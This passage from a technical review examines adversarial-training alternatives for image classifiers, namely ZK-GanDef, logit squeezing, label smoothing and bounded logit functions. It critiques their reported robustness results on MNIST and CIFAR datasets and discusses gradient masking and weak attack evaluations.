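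Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as the minimum for a new defence, and a serious evaluation also includes an attack designed for that defence. Athalye and colleagues showed how to build one when part of a defence blocks the gradient. The attacker runs the image through the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the blocking part with a smooth function that behaves similarly. A simple example is the one-pixel staircase, which rounds 0.47 up to 0.5. If the backward pass treats the staircase as if it returned its input unchanged, the attacker gets the classifier's gradient at 0.5. That gradient points upward, and following it leads to the adversarial example at 0.57.

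Networks trained with clean pairing or squeezing have no part that blocks gradients, because the penalty and the noise are used only during training and the resulting network is ordinary and differentiable. The attacker instead has to adapt the search, by changing its step size, starting points and loss.

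## ZK-GanDef: a discriminator in place of a fixed penalty

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing use a fixed penalty that pulls the logits together or shrinks them, whether or not the noise has changed them. In ZK-GanDef, Liu and colleagues replaced this penalty with a second neural network that learns during training how noise affects the logits. The classifier learns to remove the differences this network finds. They presented the method in June 2019 at a conference on dependable computer systems and reported accuracy under attack close to that of PGD training.

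### The earlier defence, GanDef

The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. A generator produces artificial images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator must produce more realistic images to keep its loss low.

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, first applied this scheme to full-knowledge adversarial training. The classifier replaces the generator and produces logits. The discriminator sees only the logits of clean and PGD images, and outputs the probability that they came from a PGD image. If it does better than chance, the logits still contain information about whether the image was attacked. The classifier is trained to predict the correct label and to remove that information from its logits.

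GanDef saves no computation, because it needs attacked images for every batch. But its experiments show what a discriminator adds, since they include a network trained on the same mixture of clean and attacked images without one. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 82.06% | 56.18% | 51.51% | 48.33% |
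| Clean and attacked | 83.70% | 52.21% | 47.11% | 43.48% |
| Clean and attacked, adversarial pairing | 84.21% | 51.63% | 46.53% | 43.28% |
| Clean and attacked, discriminator | 84.05% | 54.14% | 49.21% | 45.62% |

The discriminator raised accuracy by about two points under each attack, but the network was still less accurate than one trained only on attacked images. On MNIST the discriminator made almost no difference (95.31% with it and 95.56% without it under 40-step PGD).

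The first version of GanDef was also unstable, and its accuracy on clean MNIST images swung up and down during training. Liu and colleagues traced this to the objective, which rewarded the classifier for disguising both clean and attacked images. They removed the reward for clean images, which steadied training and raised accuracy.

### Noise in place of attacked images

ZK-GanDef keeps the two networks but trains them on clean and noisy images. A flag s records which kind each image is. If C(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y, and D(s | z) the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct flag after receiving the logits z, the objective is

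min over C, max over D of E[ −log C(y | x) ] − γ · E[ −log D(s | z) ]

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over clean and noisy images. The second is the discriminator's cross-entropy loss, weighted by γ. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce this second loss and the classifier to increase it. With γ = 0, the method is just ordinary training with some noisy images.

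Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of images, some clean and some with fresh Gaussian noise, and record the flags.
2. Hold the classifier fixed, compute the logits, and update the discriminator so that it predicts the flags better. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times.
3. Draw another batch in the same way.
4. Hold the discriminator fixed, and update the classifier to lower its cross-entropy loss minus γ times the discriminator's loss.
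5. Return to step 1.

After training, the classifier is an ordinary network and the discriminator is no longer needed. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.5 on a 0–1 scale.

Information theory gives a clearer picture of what the discriminator rewards. With equal numbers of clean and noisy images, a discriminator that has learned nothing outputs 0.5 every time and has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. One that is always right, with full confidence, has a loss of zero. The lowest loss that any discriminator can reach for a given classifier is

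log 2 − JS(P_clean, P_noisy)

where P_clean and P_noisy are the distributions of the logits for the two kinds of image, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure of distance is zero for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions that do not overlap. If the discriminator stays close to its optimum, the classifier therefore minimises

cross-entropy + γ · JS(P_clean, P_noisy)

apart from a constant. Unlike squeezing, this penalty has nothing to do with the size of the logits. If the classifier multiplies all its logits by ten, both distributions stretch equally and the divergence does not change.

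### The optimality proposition

Liu and colleagues support the design with a proposition, which the GanDef paper proves for γ = 1 and networks of unlimited capacity. When the discriminator is optimal, its loss equals H(S|Z), the uncertainty about the flag that remains once the logits are known. This cannot exceed H(S), the uncertainty about the flag before anyone looks at the logits. The classifier's cross-entropy also has a minimum, which they write as H(Z|X). The whole objective J therefore has a lower bound:

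J ≥ H(Z|X) − H(S|Z) ≥ H(Z|X) − H(S)

J reaches the bound only if the classifier models the correct answers perfectly and its logits are independent of the flag. According to the proposition, a classifier at this bound can defend against adversarial examples because perturbations no longer affect its logits.

The last step does not follow from the bound. If the logits are independent of the flag, the clean images as a group have the same distribution of logits as the noisy images, but an individual image's logits can still change when noise is added. Suppose a classifier gives a single score, positive for cats and negative for dogs, and the dataset has one cat and one dog. Without noise the cat scores 2 and the dog −2, and with noise the cat scores −2 and the dog 2. Both groups contain one score of 2 and one of −2, so no discriminator can do better than chance, even though the noise has reversed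 both answers.

Training with ZK-GanDef would not produce this classifier, because the noisy images have labels and the cross-entropy term would be very large. The cross-entropy term, not the discriminator term, therefore prevents the error, as in ordinary training with noise. Neither term prevents the error on adversarial examples, because the training set does not contain them.

The flag also marks the wrong kind of perturbation. Suppose a linear score has 784 weights of size 0.05 with mixed signs, and its values on clean images have a standard deviation of 3. Noise with σ = 0.5 adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.7, which raises the score's standard deviation from 3 to 3.08. If both distributions are normal, the best possible discriminator guesses the flag correctly about 51% of the time. The classifier almost satisfies the proposition's condition, yet an attack with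 a budget of 0.3 (0–1 scale) can move its score by 11.8, nearly four standard deviations.

In this model, the weights help the discriminator only through their Euclidean length relative to the spread of clean scores. Noise training already penalises that length, whereas an L∞ attack exploits the sum of the weights' absolute values. The discriminator therefore mostly duplicates the effect of noise training. A deep network can respond to noise in more ways than a linear score can, and the discriminator may well change the network in other respects, but the proposition gives no reason to expect those changes to make it more robust.

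In the earlier GanDef, the flag marked real attacks, but the trained networks still did not reach the independence that the proposition requires. A variant called GanDef-Comb shows this. GanDef-Comb keeps the discriminator at test time to catch adversarial images that get past the classifier. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.62% to 73.56% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.05% to 63.97%. Liu and colleagues calculated that the change improves overall accuracy when more than 41.7% of inputs are attacks.

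If flagging an attacked image counts as a success and flagging a clean one as an error, the drop in accuracy on clean images implies that the discriminator flagged 24% of the clean images the classifier got right. Flagging images at random at that rate would have raised accuracy under attack to only about 59%. The actual accuracy was much higher, so the logits must still have contained plenty of information about whether an image had been perturbed. The attacks in that test maximised only the classifier's loss, but an attacker who knows about the discriminator can include its output in the attack.

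### Results on three datasets

Under PGD, Liu and colleagues report the following accuracy:

| Dataset | ZK-GanDef | PGD adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.71% | 95.60% | +3.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.34% | 71.80% | −8.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.85% | 51.51% | +3.34 |

ZK-GanDef beat PGD training on two of the three datasets without using any attacked images. On the third, Fashion-MNIST, it trailed by its largest margin against any full-knowledge method in the paper. It beat clean pairing and squeezing by up to 49.17 points, and neither of those methods produced a working classifier on CIFAR-10.

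ZK-GanDef cut the training time per epoch by 92% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10 compared with PGD training. Most of the difference between the two reductions comes from the length of the PGD attack. PGD training with 40 steps needs 41 forward and backward passes per batch, and 8% of that is 3.3. With the 7 steps that GanDef used on CIFAR-10, it needs eight, and 48% of that is 3.8. ZK-GanDef thus seems to take as long as three or four ordinary passes per batch on either dataset, which is plausible for a method that trains on two kinds of image and runs the classifier again for each update of the discriminator. On MNIST, an epoch takes about nine seconds, slightly more than the 7.83 seconds that the same authors measured for FGSM training.

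The MNIST result is the hardest to believe. Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on the same amount of noise without a discriminator or a penalty, and these kept about 12% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with the standard budget. If 98.71% were robust accuracy, the discriminator would have added almost 87 points, although a discriminator trained on real attacks added nothing on the same dataset. ZK-GanDef would also be about ten points more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has withstood years of stronger attacks. A much simpler explanation is that the attack used to test ZK-GanDef did not work properly.

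### How far the attacks could reach

Liu and colleagues report no results for attacks with many restarts or for gradient-free attacks, the two kinds that showed Mosbach and colleagues' pairing and squeezing networks to be less robust than they had seemed. The PGD-trained MNIST network has the same accuracy (95.60%) in the ZK-GanDef and GanDef papers, so both probably used the same attack, with 40 steps of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale. That attack had overstated the robustness of the squeezed MNIST network by more than 65 points.

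The CIFAR-10 figures also call for caution, because BIM, which starts from the original image, did more damage than PGD, which starts from a random point and should be at least as strong. Liu and colleagues say their PGD attack used 20 steps, but the accuracy they report for the PGD-trained network under PGD, 51.51%, is the figure the GanDef paper gives for 7 steps. The GanDef paper gives 48.33% for 20 steps. BIM reduced the same network's accuracy to 49.21%, so PGD is weaker than BIM at 7 steps and stronger at 20.

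A random start can weaken a short attack. On the 0–255 scale, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. BIM starts in the middle of the allowed range, so it can move any pixel to either edge in four steps. PGD may start a pixel at the opposite edge, 16 away, but its seven steps cover only 14. One pixel in eight starts too far away to reach the edge even if the gradient points the same way at every step, and any change of direction increases the shortfall.

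BIM and PGD do almost equal damage when both have plenty of steps. In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) ran both attacks for 20 steps of size 2 within the same budget. A CIFAR-10 network trained on BIM images kept 46.77% accuracy under BIM and 46.80% under PGD. ZK-GanDef's lead of 3.34 points over PGD training was therefore probably measured under a 7-step attack. Longer attacks lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy by about three points, but nobody has reported how much they would lower ZK-GanDef's.

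The objective also suggests how PGD might fail on such a network. Cross-entropy training favors large logits, and the discriminator doesn't limit them, so the softmax may saturate. If the gradient then rounds to zero, PGD stays at its random starting point and tests the network only on mild noise, which the network has learned to handle. One would expect accuracy close to 99% on MNIST from such a test.

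Alternatively, the network may make clean and noisy images indistinguishable by giving nearly the same logits to every image of a class. The loss would then be flat around each image and steep near the decision boundary, like the staircase that hides the gradient in the one-pixel example. Both explanations are conjectures. An attack on the logit margin would rule out saturation. Flat regions would require a transferred attack or a gradient-free search.

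### Higher accuracy with an attack than without

Liu and colleagues also tested ZK-GanDef against DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which both search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image, calculates where the nearest boundary with another class would be, and moves the image just across it. The network is not actually linear, so DeepFool repeats these steps until the predicted class changes.

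In one test, the network classified 79.33% of the original images correctly and 86.08% of the DeepFool images, so the attack seems to have raised its accuracy by almost seven points.

This can happen because DeepFool moves an image away from the class that the network predicts, which is not always the correct one. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, DeepFool pushes the image out of the dog region, and the nearest other region may well be the cat region, in which case the attack corrects the mistake. The network had misclassified 20.67% of the original images, so DeepFool must have corrected at least a third of these to produce the reported gain, and more if it caused any new errors.

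A sound count of the images that withstand the attack excludes those the network misclassified beforehand, even if it classifies them correctly afterward. The attacker may choose any perturbation within the budget, including none, so the attack succeeds on any image that is already misclassified. The published totals only show that the share of images classified correctly both before and after the attack is between 65.41% and 79.33%. It would be 65.41% if every image that the network originally got wrong became correct under attack.

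Even 65% accuracy would be surprisingly high against DeepFool, which normally continues until the network misclassifies the input. Accuracy that high suggests that the attack ran out of steps, or that the experimenters shrank its perturbations to fit a budget it wasn't designed for. The same applies to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also has no fixed budget. For both attacks, the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network is a better measure of its robustness than the remaining accuracy.

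### Why pairing and squeezing failed to train on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues conclude that clean pairing and squeezing do not scale to CIFAR-10, and present ZK-GanDef's success there as an advantage. Kannan and colleagues had tested them only on MNIST and SVHN. But other groups have trained both on CIFAR-10:

| Source | Network | Noise σ, 0–1 scale | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Plain convolutional | 0.5 | Training failed |
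| Mosbach and colleagues | ResNet20-v2 | 0.06 | 73.9% (pairing), 81.7% (squeezing) |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Wide-ResNet | 0.08 to 0.12 | 89.9% to 92.7% (squeezing) |

The noise is the most obvious difference. Liu and colleagues used about eight times as much as Mosbach and colleagues, and four to six times as much as Shafahi and colleagues. The pixels of CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so noise with σ = 0.5 varies twice as much as the pixels do. The same noise is tolerable on MNIST because the digits are nearly pure white on black.

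Noise cannot be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues also tried less noise and did not change their conclusion, and ZK-GanDef was also trained with the full amount of noise. Its task was easier in one respect, because some of its training images were clean, whereas the usual recipe for pairing and squeezing adds noise to all of them.

The choice of network probably contributed. The CIFAR-10 classifier listed in the GanDef paper is a stack of nine convolutional layers without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network for each batch, which makes training less sensitive to their size. The other two groups used residual networks, which normally include it and also have shortcuts around their layers that help gradients reach the early ones.

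Adversarial logit pairing had already diverged with this classifier on CIFAR-10 in the GanDef experiments. Liu and colleagues changed the optimiser, learning rate, initial weights and weight decay, but training worked only when they cut the weight of the pairing term to 0.01. These runs used no Gaussian noise, so the network and the penalty were enough to cause the failure. Mosbach and colleagues trained a residual network with adversarial pairing at a pairing weight of 0.5.

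The form of the penalty matters as well. Liu and colleagues penalise the norm of the logits, not its square, and this can stop a network from starting to learn. Early in training all the logits are small. If they average zero, the cross-entropy loss for ten classes is then roughly

log 10 − z_y

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. Let r be the length of the logit vector, and let c describe how well it points towards the correct class, from 0 for random guesses to 1 for perfect ones. The average of z_y is then about 0.95cr. Larger logits lower the cross-entropy by 0.95cr but raise the penalty by λr, so they are worthwhile only if

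c > λ / 0.95

With λ = 0.5, c has to exceed 0.53 before larger logits reduce the loss. For an untrained network given very noisy images, c is far below that, and the penalty drives the logits to zero. With the squared norm, the penalty is λr², which is negligible when r is small, so learning can begin with any c above zero. Shafahi and colleagues also penalise the unsquared norm, and report that training on CIFAR-10 often fails when the weight is large.

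ZK-GanDef's penalty has an upper limit, which may be why it trained where the others did not. The classifier could minimize the penalty by giving every image the same logits, but this would lower the loss by at most 0.69γ and leave a cross-entropy loss of log 10, or 2.3. Unless γ is above 3.3, a classifier that labels every image correctly has a lower total loss, even if it incurs the full penalty. This makes ZK-GanDef easier to tune, a modest advantage, but does not show that pairing and squeezing cannot scale. Successful training also does not guarantee robustness, since the CIFAR-10 networks of Mosbach and colleagues had almost none under strong attacks.

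### What the same authors did next

In the month of the ZK-GanDef conference, the same three authors returned to generating adversarial examples in a paper they posted, *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019). Their method takes one gradient step per pass through the data and saves the perturbed images as the starting point for the next pass, so each image undergoes a long attack spread over many passes. It starts again from the original images every 20 passes. On MNIST, the network kept 94.04% accuracy under 30-step BIM, and each training pass took 18.68 seconds, compared with 142.37 seconds for training on 30-step BIM images. The paper does not mention ZK-GanDef.

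The 2020 paper develops this method further. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 43.78% accuracy under 20-step PGD, three points lower than PGD training, and took 76% less time than training on BIM images. ZK-GanDef saved 52% on the same dataset, but against a different baseline. Liu and colleagues cite ZK-GanDef in the 2020 paper only for the computational demands of adversarial training and do not compare their method with it.

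Liu and colleagues also examine ATDA, a similar defence by another group. It trains on FGSM images and adds a loss that brings the means and covariances of the outputs for clean and attacked images closer together. It also matches distributions, then, but with fixed statistics instead of a discriminator. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 65.77% under FGSM and 8.32% under 20-step PGD. Liu and colleagues call the original evaluation, which used half the perturbation budget, misleading.

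Their MNIST tests of ATDA again show that measured accuracy depends heavily on how far the attack can reach. ATDA kept 73.97% accuracy against 30 BIM steps, each a thirtieth of the budget, which reach the edge of the budget only if the gradient never changes sign. Accuracy fell to 42.34% against 40 steps of a tenth of the budget, which can reach the edge even if the gradient sometimes changes sign.

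To test whether only the FGSM images were at fault, Liu and colleagues, who also proposed ZK-GanDef, added ATDA's matching loss to training on BIM images. The loss did not improve accuracy against BIM, and at higher weights it reduced accuracy under PGD. Their explanation is that PGD's random start violates the statistical assumptions behind the loss. ZK-GanDef's discriminator does not rely on such assumptions about the shape of the distributions, so the result does not directly apply to it. But it is evidence that similar outputs for two groups of images do not guarantee robustness, even when one group consists of real attacks.

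Nobody appears to have published a retrained copy of ZK-GanDef or an independent attack on it. The Square Attack would take little compute as a first test, and a single run of it revealed the weakness of the MNIST networks trained with logit pairing and logit squeezing.

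## Label smoothing and logit squeezing as a replacement for adversarial training

In October 2019, four months after ZK-GanDef, Shafahi and colleagues reported that networks trained without adversarial examples, using Gaussian noise combined with label smoothing or logit squeezing, were often more robust than adversarially trained ones and took a fraction of the computation to train. They first measured how adversarial training changes a network's logits, then looked for a more efficient way to produce the same changes.

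### The lead and the gradients

Suppose that a network gives the correct class y a logit z_y and some wrong class j a logit z_j. If the network is roughly linear near the image, a perturbation δ changes the lead of the correct class to

(z_y − z_j) + δ · (∇z_y − ∇z_j)

where the gradients are with respect to the pixels. An attacker lowers this lead fastest by moving every pixel by the full budget ε against the sign of the gradient difference. The lead then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute differences, and it reaches zero when the budget is

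ε_L = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

This is the distance estimate behind Croce and Hein's argument that rescaling the logits changes nothing.

Suppose the correct class's logit for an MNIST image is 6 higher than another class's. If the gradients of the two logits differ by 0.05 per pixel on average, the denominator is 0.05 × 784 = 39.2 and ε_L is 0.15, half the standard budget of 0.3 (0–1 scale). A class with a lower logit can require a smaller perturbation than the class with the second-largest logit. For example, a class that trails by 8, but whose gradient difference sums to 80, requires a perturbation of only 0.1.

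Shafahi and colleagues checked the estimate by comparing the share of test images whose ε_L exceeded the budget with accuracy under a one-step attack. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, the estimate predicted 55.0% accuracy and the measured accuracy was 56.2%. On MNIST, where the budget is much larger, the estimate predicted 56.7% and the measured accuracy was 95.3%. The close match on CIFAR-10 is limited evidence of the estimate's reliability, because a one-step attack relies on the same linear approximation. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 45.8%.

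A defence can raise the ratio by widening the lead, shrinking the gradients, or aligning the gradients of the two logits so that a perturbation that lowers the correct logit also lowers the wrong one. Adversarial training narrows the lead, because attacked images keep the network's error rate high during training and cross-entropy penalises confident errors, so smaller leads give a lower loss. But it shrinks the gradients far more than the lead and aligns them slightly better, so the ratio still rises. If adversarial training halved the lead in the MNIST example and cut the gradient difference to a fifth, ε_L would rise from 0.15 to 0.38, which exceeds the attacker's budget.

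The logits also shrink, and they shrink more when the training attack is stronger. Shafahi and colleagues therefore suspected that small logits and small gradients occur together, and that penalizing the logits might also reduce the gradients.

### Noise and penalty on MNIST

The two penalties are label smoothing and logit squeezing. Label smoothing with strength α changes the target for the correct class from 1 to 1 − α + α/n, where n is the number of classes, and gives every other class α/n. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the targets are 0.82 and 0.02, which a network matches when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by 3.7. With α = 0.95, the targets are 0.145 and 0.095, and the ideal gap is 0.42. Logit squeezing adds β times the norm of the logits to the loss. The norm is taken over a whole batch, so β is not comparable with the per-image weights λ in other papers.

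Neither penalty worked by itself on MNIST. The table shows accuracy under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3:

| Penalty | Noise σ | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 99.2% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Squeezing, β = 2 | 0 | 64.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Squeezing, β = 2 | 0.5 | 99.2% | 79.1% | 78.4% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.5 | 99.2% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
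| PGD adversarial training | – | 98.8% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The network trained with logit squeezing but no noise is a poor control because it misclassified a third of the clean images. The one trained with label smoothing is better evidence, since it was as accurate as any other network on clean images but the attack fooled it on every image.

Accuracy under the cross-entropy attack depends heavily on the amount of noise. With α fixed at 0.2, it was 15.6% at σ = 0.1, 55.5% at 0.2 and 71.0% at 0.3. It peaked at about 77% between 0.4 and 0.5, then fell to 66.3% at 0.7. The strength of the smoothing hardly matters, and with σ = 0.5, accuracy stayed between 74% and 79% as α went from 0.2 to 0.95. This fits Beck and colleagues' theory for linear models, in which the strength of a logit penalty changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. Squeezing behaved similarly for β between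 2 and 5, but at β = 10 training collapsed, leaving 12.9% accuracy on clean images.

Longer training also helped. With α = 0.95 and σ = 0.3, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 60.7% after 100,000 iterations to 74.0% after 400,000 and 83.6% after two million. But two million ordinary iterations take a lot of computation, about as much as 49,000 iterations of 40-step PGD training.

### Why the noise matters

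Shafahi and colleagues explain the interaction in terms of the data manifold, the thin region of image space that contains realistic digits. A penalty flattens the network's response only where there are training images, which all lie on the manifold. Adversarial examples lie just off it, as do noisy training images, so adding noise extends the flattening to the region where the attacker searches.

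Their measurements fit this account. Noise alone mainly widened the leads. Smoothing alone reduced the gradient difference, but the leads also collapsed, and robustness fell a little. Noise and smoothing together made the gradients much smaller and better aligned. Squeezing with noise shrank the gradients without improving their alignment, but it also widened the leads, which neither adversarial training nor smoothing does.

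The same happens in a linear model, where noise turns part of the squeezing penalty into weight decay that does not fade as confidence grows. Label smoothing works similarly, since both penalties give the lead a finite target. Steep gradients make the lead on noisy copies fluctuate around that target, which raises the loss.

The fluctuations in the lead have to become very small before they help against an L∞ attack. For a linear score with evenly spread weights to withstand a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, noise with σ = 0.5 must typically shift the lead by no more than 6% of its size (0.5 / (0.3 × 28)). When cross-entropy has driven a lead to 10, a shift of 0.6 has almost no effect on the loss. A finite target penalizes the shift, but only weakly, which may be why the benefit took so many iterations to appear.

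The combined methods also resemble adversarial training in their effect on the network's hidden units. On MNIST, adversarial training left about 400 of the 1,024 units in the last layer before the logits almost inactive, and both penalties did the same when combined with noise. This similarity did not make the methods equally robust, as the 14-point gap in the table shows.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

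The claim that these methods outperform adversarial training rests on results for colour images. Shafahi and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with much stronger penalties and compared them with Mądry and colleagues' network. The budget was 8 on the 0–255 scale, which the noise levels below also use.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | PGD, 20 steps, logit loss |
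|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 20 | 92.7% | 76.4% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| Squeezing, β = 10, σ = 30 | 90.5% | 72.1% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, σ = 20 | 92.9% | 75.3% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95, σ = 30 | 90.7% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

The squeezed network in the top row beat adversarial training by 6.7 points under the cross-entropy attack and was also five points more accurate on clean images. It trained for 160,000 iterations and the adversarially trained network for 80,000, but each batch of adversarial training needed eight forward and backward passes, so adversarial training took about four times as much computation.

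The lead shrinks to 48.8% against 45.8% when each network is judged by its lower accuracy under the two attacks. Some smoothed networks had a much larger gap between the attacks. One that trained for 320,000 iterations with α = 0.95 and σ = 40 kept 46.8% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 19.3% under the attack on logits, which is strong evidence that the cross-entropy gradient was misleading.

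On CIFAR-100, the best squeezed network kept 30.9% accuracy under 20 PGD steps and 26.0% under 200, while an adversarially trained network kept 17.1% and 16.5%. But Shafahi and colleagues trained that baseline with a PGD attack of only two steps, and a properly trained one removes the lead. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.4% for ordinary PGD training on a wide residual network of the same size, under a stronger attack called A³, which adapts its random starting points to the network. Squeezing is still more accurate on clean images, at 70.2% against 62.9%.

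### Longer attacks

Shafahi and colleagues tested one of their CIFAR-10 networks further, the squeezed one with σ = 30. Nine restarts of the 20-step cross-entropy attack lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%. They then lengthened the attack on the logits:

| PGD steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.7% |
| 40 | 45.3% |
| 100 | 42.4% |
| 400 | 41.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.9% |

They describe the decline as slight, but it takes the method from ahead of adversarial training to about five points behind, as they acknowledge. Its true robust accuracy is probably lower still, because they report no attack that combined many steps with many restarts, and Mosbach and colleagues had needed both, with larger steps, to show that their networks trained with logit squeezing were vulnerable.

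To check for gradient masking, they raised the budget until the attack succeeded on every image, which happened with a budget of 255 and 200 steps. But at a budget of 50, six times the standard one, the network still classified 14.5% of images correctly after 30 steps. The adversarially trained networks of Mosbach and colleagues had at most 10.5% accuracy under strong attacks at a budget of 16. A squeezed network is unlikely to be more robust at three times that budget, so the attack was probably missing adversarial examples.

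They also plotted the loss around eight images along two random directions and found it smooth, but random directions reveal little about the directions an attacker would choose. In a second set of plots that included the gradient direction, the loss changed much more along that direction. The gradient was therefore useful near these images, though the plots don't show that it led to the worst perturbation.

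In one row of the appendix, a network with α = 0.9 and σ = 30 kept 33.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 2.0% under a single FGSM step with the same budget. If these figures are correct, the network's robust accuracy is at most 2%, and the gap is the clearest sign of masking on Athalye and colleagues' list. However, the same network scored almost exactly 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing, on every kind of transferred image, while networks with slightly weaker or stronger smoothing scored around 70%. An error in the evaluation is as likely to explain these results as an unusual loss surface.

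Shafahi and colleagues defended squeezing as faster than adversarial training, more accurate on clean images, and better against one-step attacks and transferred images. Resistance to one-step attacks is of little use against an attacker who can take more steps. The results on transferred images depend on which network the images come from. Shafahi and colleagues used images from an adversarially trained network, which do the most damage to networks trained in the same way. Summers and Dinneen found that a label-smoothed network scored 75.6% on images from an adversarially trained network, compared with 58.0% for an adversarially trained one. On images from an ordinary network, the adversarially trained network did better, scoring 69.8% to the label-smoothed network's 66.7%.

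In 2019, speed was a good argument for replacing adversarial training. By 2026, the fast adversarial training method in *FastAT Benchmark* kept more accuracy under AutoAttack than the squeezed network had kept under 1,000 PGD steps, a weaker test. In Stalder and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the best result for adversarial training without extra preprocessing is 73.7%, also under AutoAttack at 8/255. That is about 33 points above the squeezed network's figure.

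### Curvature beyond the image

The ratio ε_L uses only the logits and gradients at the original image. Suppose that the lead falls along the attack direction as

3 − 10t − 100t²

where t is the size of the perturbation. At the image the lead is 3 and the slope is −10, so the linear estimate is 0.3. The quadratic term makes the lead fall faster further out, and it reaches zero at t = 0.13. For a budget of 0.2, the estimate would count this image as safe when it is not.

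Training that flattens the network around each image makes this kind of error more likely. It makes the denominator of ε_L small where the estimate measures it, but the logits still have to change somewhere between an image of a cat and one of a dog. If the decision boundary stays where it was, the change becomes steeper further out. Shafahi and colleagues observed that a larger ε_L does not always mean greater robustness. Less noise gave larger values of ε_L and better results against FGSM, but more noise gave better results against iterative attacks.

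### Tests on similar networks

The closest thing to an independent check is Summers and Dinneen's test of a similar network, trained on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing but no noise. With perturbations limited to 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, its accuracy was 41.7% under 10 PGD steps, 34.4% under 20 and 7.2% under 1,000. Going from 20 steps to 1,000 changed an adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 0.1 points. The black-box attack SPSA reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.9%. The defence failed much sooner on other datasets, where 20 steps reduced accuracy to 1.3% on SVHN and 0.2% on CIFAR-100.

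Shafahi's squeezed network lost about nine points between 20 and 1,000 steps, while the network trained with label smoothing alone lost 27. Shafahi's network used a different penalty and added noise, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped, but it suggests that the two together help more than label smoothing alone.

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether small logits are enough for robustness. Logit squeezing with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm of the logits keeps each logit between −1/λ and 1/λ at the minimum of the loss. A simpler way to bound the logits is to pass them through tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1, but tanh only approaches those limits, so training pushes its inputs towards infinity.

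In their CIFAR-10 experiments with logit squeezing and label smoothing, accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255 was almost zero once the average logit norm exceeded about seven. Networks with tanh had small logits but were just as fragile when the inputs to tanh were large. Bounding the logits is therefore not enough to make a network robust, which agrees with Croce and Hein's point about scale.

Kanai and colleagues replaced tanh with a function that has a peak:

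g(z) = 2(zs + s − zs²) − 1, with s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function rises to about 1.2 at z = 2.4 and then falls back towards 1, with a matching trough on the negative side. The loss is lowest when the correct class is at the peak and every other class is at the trough, so pushing the inputs further does not reduce it. With ten classes and no extra scaling, the correct class's output is then 2.4 higher than the others, which gives it a probability of 55%.

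Past the function's peak, its slope has the wrong sign and could steer an attack in the wrong direction. To test this, they replaced the function with tanh while computing the attack, then ran the resulting images through the original network. On networks without adversarial training, this worked better than the direct attack only for budgets above 10/255, so the reversed slope was not the main obstacle at the standard budget.

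They also ran the gradient-free Square Attack, with a budget of 8/255 and 5,000 queries, on CIFAR-10 networks trained without Gaussian noise.

| Network and training | No penalty | Squeezing | Smoothing | Bounded function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 0.3% | 20.1% | 27.6% | 31.7% |
| Wide residual network, clean images | 0.2% | 30.2% | 38.4% | 30.8% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 54.5% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
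| Wide residual network, adversarial training | 59.7% | 59.7% | 60.0% | 60.9% |

Kanai and colleagues conclude from the upper two rows that logit penalties do more than hide gradients. The penalties did make a gradient-free search harder, but withstanding 5,000 queries is weak evidence of robustness in networks of this kind. Fu and colleagues' heavily smoothed network, for example, lost almost all its accuracy when PGD used diverse starting points.

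### Penalties on top of adversarial training

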